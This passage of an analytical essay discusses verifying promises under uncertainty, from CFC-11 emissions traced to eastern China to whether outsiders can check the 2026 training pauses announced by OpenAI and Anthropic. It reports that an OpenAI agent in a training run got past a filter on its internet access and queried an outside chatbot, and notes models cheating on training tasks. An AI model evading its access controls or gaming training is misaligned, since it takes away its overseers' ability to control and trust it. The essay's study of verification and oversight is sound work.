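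Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* explains how scientists used monitoring stations to locate the source. Stations outside Asia recorded signals consistent with falling regional emissions. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes when polluted air passed overhead, and these grew after 2012. The scientists then used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled. Their account for Dialogue Earth traces the increase mainly to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces of eastern China. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

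Extra emissions over those four years totaled about 28,000 tonnes. Production was probably larger, because foam keeps much of the gas used to make it. Whoever made the chemical did business for several years before outsiders published evidence of a rise.

The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production facilities over the preceding years. Researchers using the same two stations later found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the roughly 7,200 tonnes a year before the rise. Adding the rise of 7,000 tonnes to that earlier figure gives a peak of about 14,000 tonnes a year, so emissions fell by nearly two thirds within about two years.

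The fall is some of the best evidence against the innocent explanation, because regulators can close a factory but cannot stop old foam from leaking. A wave of demolition would have had to double the leakage and then stop almost completely just as attention turned to the region. New production followed by enforcement explains both the rise and the fall more easily.

The measurements do not show which industry was responsible, or who knew. The parties to the Protocol are governments, but the suspected offenders were companies. A national government that wanted to comply might have failed to notice illegal plants, or officials might have noticed and done nothing. The same plume would reach Gosan in either case. The laboratory experiments with groups could not include a player divided in this way. China's later closures show that its government could act, but they are weaker evidence of what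 it knew before 2018.

The scientists could not locate the source of about half of the rise, and The Conversation notes gaps in the network for detecting regional emissions. A factory upwind of a monitoring station is much easier to catch than one that is not.

### Cheats who leave no trace

These records include a deliberate defection only if somebody noticed it. Place could write about A&P's dummy instructions because National had received them too. If A&P had sent them only to American and Spreckels, the contract figures might have looked normal, and historians would have found nothing. Apart from a few later memoranda, the refiners' notes cover only January 1929 to July 1930, and their writer had strong opinions about how the Institute should work.

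Nobody can therefore use these cases to calculate how often rivals cheat under cover of noise, because historians can count only the breaches that came to light. A clean record is weaker evidence of honesty when the monitoring is poorer. Suppose that Rose again thinks 20 per cent of partners are dishonest, and that her checks never accuse an honest one. If the checks catch half of the dishonest partners, a clean result lowers the probability that Bill is dishonest to 11 per cent. If they catch one in ten, the probability falls only to 18 per cent.

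Accusations need the same treatment. If Rose accuses 90 per cent of dishonest partners and 30 per cent of honest ones, an accusation raises the probability that Bill is dishonest from 20 to 43 per cent, so he is still more likely to be honest. If her method is so biased that she accuses nearly everyone, an accusation barely changes that probability. American estimates of Soviet yields came close to this when analysts used too small a correction, because a Soviet test at the legal limit would have looked like a violation.

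An accuser's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how often the same method leads to false accusations. American and Spreckels confessed, so their guilt was clear without that error rate. Seismologists had to check their method against explosions of known yield, and atmospheric scientists compared Asian stations with stations elsewhere. Rolph was ready to cut prices based only on his own disappointing sales and his belief about the share he deserved.

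## What outsiders can see of an AI developer's pause

Rolph could count his own sales, but a company that wants to know whether a rival has stopped training an AI model has less evidence, because the training happens inside data centres and may not lead to a product for months. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each announced that they had halted or postponed some of their work. These were conditional pauses, meaning commitments to halt or slow some AI work that depend on rivals or on stated conditions. Both companies' conditions concerned their own safeguards, not a rival's behaviour.

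Developers build a model in stages, and they can stop one stage while continuing another. In pretraining, the slowest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning then trains it to carry out tasks by rewarding good attempts. Inference means running a finished model for customers or for the developer's own researchers, who increasingly use models to help build new ones.

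### What stopped and what went on

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The term "deployment-focused" implies that some reinforcement learning was not focused on deployment, and only OpenAI could say which runs belonged in each category.

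In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quotes the company as pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, such as a web browser. The phrase could mean that OpenAI stopped all training of those models, or only training that involved tools. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, describes a pause in "training and evaluation" of its most capable models and does not mention tools. It refers to the pause in the past tense but does not give an end date.

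On 12 September, between the two OpenAI pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that AI could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it, and called for slower development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* (2026).

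Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay in a second part, published on 30 November. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted the passage on the internet forum LessWrong. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he would extend it if necessary but considers a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

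Smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei concedes in the notes to his essay that they will make up for part of the delay, though far from all. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

The essay introduced a second restriction. After Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is a trial, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026, in Japanese). The report adds that researchers may use the model for safety and security work during the wait once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator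 could extend.

| | What stopped | What continued | What a checker would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | "Deployment-focused" reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Work outside that category | A list of reinforcement learning runs and the purpose of each |
| OpenAI, September | Tool-using work with the most capable models, and possibly all their training | Work with less capable models | Which models ran, when, and with which tools |
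| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects | Activity on the training clusters, and the original schedule |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security work | The date training ended, and every internal use of the model after it |

Only employees and any outsiders the companies let in could see the things in the last column.

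Neither company stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and both companies said they meant to slow down rather than stop. By the end of the month Anthropic had put further general releases of frontier models on hold until it was better at flagging misuse. The source for this hold is Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned and hostile commentary, though Lotz also mentions paused launches.

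Freedom Bunker also counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google is not known to have promised a pause, so these releases broke no commitment, but they show what a developer may lose by pausing while others carry on. Developers usually finish training a model some time before releasing it, so these releases reveal little about what Google was training in those weeks. The same is true of Anthropic's November releases and its own training.

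### Where the cover comes from

A developer accused of breaking one of these commitments could use either excuse, chance or a vague rule.

AI developers now run agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Agents are an unusual source of accidents because they can do things that no employee chose. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI traced its September pause to an agent in a training run that got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. An agent could similarly continue work that its operators believed they had stopped, and a rival who saw the result could not tell whether anyone at the company had intended it.

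Ordinary delays can make a developer look restrained. Chips arrive late, a data set needs cleaning, or a run fails and has to start again. Suppose a developer begins a major pretraining run every six months on average, and these delays make the gap vary with a standard deviation of six weeks. About one gap in six would then be at least six weeks longer than average without any deliberate pause. If the developer paused for six weeks before every run, an outsider would need to observe about four runs to detect the difference with reasonable confidence, which would take two years or more. The outsider would also have to know the usual gap, and developers rarely announce when a run begins.

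Without exact dates, outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic's delay was. The months the company named fit any delay from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). Amodei's figure of "at least six weeks" rules out delays shorter than 42 days, but it measures the delay from a plan that outsiders never saw.

Most of the cover in these announcements comes from vague categories. Anthropic has to choose the measure by which a model "advances the frontier." It also has to decide when training has finished and the 14 days begin, since a model goes through several rounds of training. If a developer keeps adjusting a model for a month after its main training, it could count the wait from the start or the end of that month.

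The exemption for safety work is harder to define. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, predicts in its proposals *How to pace the US frontier* that regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. Developers know far more than regulators about their own projects, and most projects probably mix the two. For example, a tool that spots models cheating on their training tasks makes the models safer and the training more effective. In one of the group's scenarios, a developer spends 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research, 5 per cent on making models more capable and the rest on serving customers. The group assumes that the safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would, so the effective capability effort doubles without anyone breaking a rule.

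Even the simplest pause in these proposals has gaps. It would make companies use all their computing power for outside customers, but AI Futures Project notes that they could still generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and that their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. Under a looser rule, a company might train on records of customers' activity or have another firm generate data for it, so the group proposes banning both.

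Capability gains can also have several causes. If a developer promises to wait before using a new model to build the next, and the next turns out to be far better than anyone expected, the developer may have broken its promise, but better ideas from human researchers or more chips could produce the same gain. OpenAI has already had to explain such a jump. Its pretraining scores improved steeply in 2026, and according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company mainly credits its long-term investment in research and computing, and automation only in part. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Outsiders cannot check how it divided the credit.

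Scientists who suspected new production of CFC-11 had an advantage over outsiders watching an AI developer's pause, because any rise in emissions needed an explanation. AI models improve every year even when every developer keeps its promises, and nobody knows how fast they would improve under a given pause.

### A common measure of progress

A shared measure of progress might supply some of that missing baseline. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November and published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors to judge where the company stands. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and record the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the usual form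 of the score is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model assigned to the correct token. The last column of the table shows the published scores converted this way.

| | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | Typical probability of the correct token |
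|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Microsoft's score is comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test set and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Otherwise, equally good models can get different scores. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 200 for each. The first model scores 0.80 if its tokenizer produces 250 tokens, and the second scores 1.00 if its tokenizer produces 200 longer ones. That gap is about as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and the level below which OpenAI says transformative abilities appeared. Dividing by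 bytes instead of tokens removes the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggesting that companies may need to do this.

If developers agreed to stop at a score of 0.70 without settling the tokenizer and the test set, the rule would still be vague, because each could choose a method that left it room to continue and defend that method as reasonable. Chance also affects the score. OpenAI admits that it held back little data for its test, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its graph is an artefact of the measurement. Developers would need a common definition of the score to address the first problem and a larger test set to address the second.

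The score would also miss some kinds of progress. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by training models further after pretraining. An outsider who watched only the perplexity score would have concluded that the company had almost stopped improving its models.

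OpenAI's graph ends with GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model. An outsider can't tell from the newer model's score when OpenAI trained it, or whether the training was related to the September pause. If the pause covered only work with tools, it may not have affected pretraining.

OpenAI's 30 November statement, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes to build limits on this measure. The first principle would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, starting with a test of how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity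 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set no first limit or date. Until someone does, no developer can break the agreement or show that it is keeping it.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to publish their scores too. He explained that Anthropic might stay silent for a while because it had just sold shares to the public, American rules restricted what it could say until 14 December, and investors might sue if it published a number that its prospectus had left out. A developer may therefore withhold a score for legal or strategic reasons, much as a sugar refiner could withhold its sales figures for ordinary commercial reasons.

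### Can anyone outside tell?

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, it could describe a natural gap between runs as a pause. Another commenter was suspicious of the timing because the six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress was seated. Anthropic had also listed its shares on 19 November. The same doubt applies to any developer that announces a pause, since the announcement can earn it goodwill from the public and legislators whether or not its plans have changed.

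Roger Dearnaley, replying to the post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. A company that only wanted credit for an ordinary gap would have no reason to do that. An apology that requires a sacrifice is believable for the same reason. Outsiders also have only the company's word for the transfers, but employees would know whether their colleagues had moved.

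#### The prospectus

Mowshowitz cites investors' right to sue as a restraint on Anthropic's publishing, but that right could also make a company's statements more believable. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement in the documents for a share offering, and the company is liable even if the error was innocent.

That protects the reader only where the company has made a definite claim. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so an investor could hardly use that sentence to complain that Anthropic had trained a model on schedule. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading. Investors who sue over a statement made after trading begins generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly,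 so a plausible innocent explanation again helps the company.

Liability also gives lawyers a reason to remove detail, because a precise commitment, with dates and a definition of pretraining, would be easier to check and to sue over. For every developer that sells shares to the public, the law deters outright lies better than it deters vague promises.

#### Staff

Jacob Young, answering Archimedes, imagined that somebody at Anthropic would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Large secret training runs do need many people. If 100 employees know of one and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, that falls to about 10 per cent. Employees who share a loyalty to the company, or a fear of losing their shares, do not decide independently, which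 lowers the chance further.

Many employees of AI developers are willing to speak in general terms. According to AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The group thinks that interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their computing power, if the government punished violations harshly.

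Whistleblowers are most useful against breaches they can recognise. Anyone working on a secret pretraining run during an announced delay would know that something was wrong. But an engineer who used a new model on the tenth day of a 14-day wait, in a project her manager had classed as safety research, might see nothing to report. She would know only her own part of the work, and the classification might be right.

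#### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators could put those parts together. Anthropic committed to giving them employee-like access, OpenAI followed, and Amodei asks Congress in his second essay to require such access. Evaluators with access to the computing clusters could check the delay to pretraining fairly easily, because a major run occupies a very large number of chips for weeks. The 14-day wait would be much harder to check, since a breach might consist of many small requests to a model that staff were allowed to use for other purposes.

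In another post on thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised. He attributes this to the cost and inconvenience of protecting intellectual property, which he thinks even a well-meaning company would face. Each restriction may be reasonable, but evaluators cannot vouch for work they cannot see. They may also know more than they can publish. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote a report on Anthropic, and Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, suspects that the unredacted version contains Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity scores.

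A developer can control what outsiders learn more easily in a written report than during a visit. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could design a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and keeps another as its own policy. The two may serve different purposes, but a reader of the legal one may not learn which rules the company actually follows.

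To avoid some of these judgements, AI Futures Project proposes that developers reserve a share of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, not whether it counted as safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would bear the whole expense and give the benefit to its competitors. The group suggests starting at 5 per cent, low enough to do little damage if companies used all of it on capabilities. It concedes that full publication could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best code out of it.

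The group proposes a longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. Auditors would still have to decide which uses count as research. The group would prefer no exemption for safety work if an exemption made the rule too easy to game. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, which lets researchers study a new model quickly but makes the rule harder to check.

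Outside checks bring their own risks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. AI Futures Project similarly worries that a hostile government could use judgements of companies' risk levels to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power that applied equally to every company would be harder to misuse this way.

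### Which experimental findings carry over

Students in the experiments could break an agreement alone and unseen, for a few dollars. A developer would need many employees to break one, and billions may depend on the result. The companies also announced their pauses to the public and promised each other nothing, so they are more like a dictator-game player with an audience than like Bill, although a rival may watch them to decide whether to slow down.

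The finding that people read an unclear rule in their own favour probably applies best to AI developers. Proposers who stood to gain were more likely to call a coin toss fair, and people made errors in their own favour in simple sums. These effects did not depend on anyone intending to cheat, and the people who classify research at an AI developer usually benefit if the work goes ahead. It is unclear whether higher stakes would make them more careful or more biased. Colleagues may challenge a self-serving reading, but those who own shares in the company have the same interest in accepting it.

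Delegation is a normal part of running a company. In dictator game experiments, dictators who hired agents kept the ones who gave recipients nothing. An executive could similarly promote managers whose safety projects happened to improve the models, without ever ordering a breach. An evaluator could look for this by comparing the projects a company calls safety research with its stated reasons for promoting their managers.

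It is harder to say whether cover makes deliberate breaches more common. Excuses mattered most in games where being fair was cheap, and hardly at all where it was expensive and most people were openly selfish. Pausing is expensive, and a developer unwilling to accept the cost can decline, just as many trustees openly kept the money. The developers that do announce a pause may be unusually committed to it, or they may be the ones that gain most from looking committed. The experiments cannot separate these groups because the researchers decided who would face the choice.

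The evidence from repeated games is somewhat reassuring, since hardly anyone spaced out defections to exploit a lenient partner. But those players could expect several more rounds, while some people in the AI industry think the race may soon end. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage, expected Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was only a few months away. That exception matters because Rose can overlook less when another round is less likely. In the most rewarding Harvard game, the most she can overlook falls from 62 per cent to 33 per cent if the chance of another round drops from 7/8 to one half. At one third, retaliating every time is only just enough to deter Bill, and below that nothing she does in the next round will deter him. The same reasoning applies to every developer that believes the race is nearly over.

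Developers also train too few major models for Rose to learn much by counting defections. Her methods for catching a partner who defects too often needed dozens or hundreds of rounds, and a company may begin only two or three major training runs a year. Each pause is therefore close to a first offence, after which even a false claim of good intentions tends to work, as it did at Nottingham.

The student groups were no more inclined to defect than individuals, but they had no separate departments. At an AI developer, a chief executive can announce a pause in good faith while a team under pressure to improve the next model interprets it loosely.

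### No established breach

As of early December 2026, no AI developer, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had been publicly shown to have used ambiguity to break a pause. The closest thing on record is Mowshowitz's complaint about evaluators' access, which concerns a promise of openness that the companies have only partly kept. He does not accuse them of secretly training models.

The lack of any known breach is weak evidence that the companies kept their word. OpenAI and Anthropic made the four commitments within about four months, and the 14-day wait had barely begun. If each commitment had a 20 per cent chance of being deliberately breached and outsiders discovered one breach in ten, there would be a 92 per cent chance that they heard of none, compared with 100 per cent if nobody had cheated.

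Treating the ambiguity as a sign of cheating would be just as unfair. OpenAI writes that it has to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and this would be just as true if every other lab were meeting those standards.
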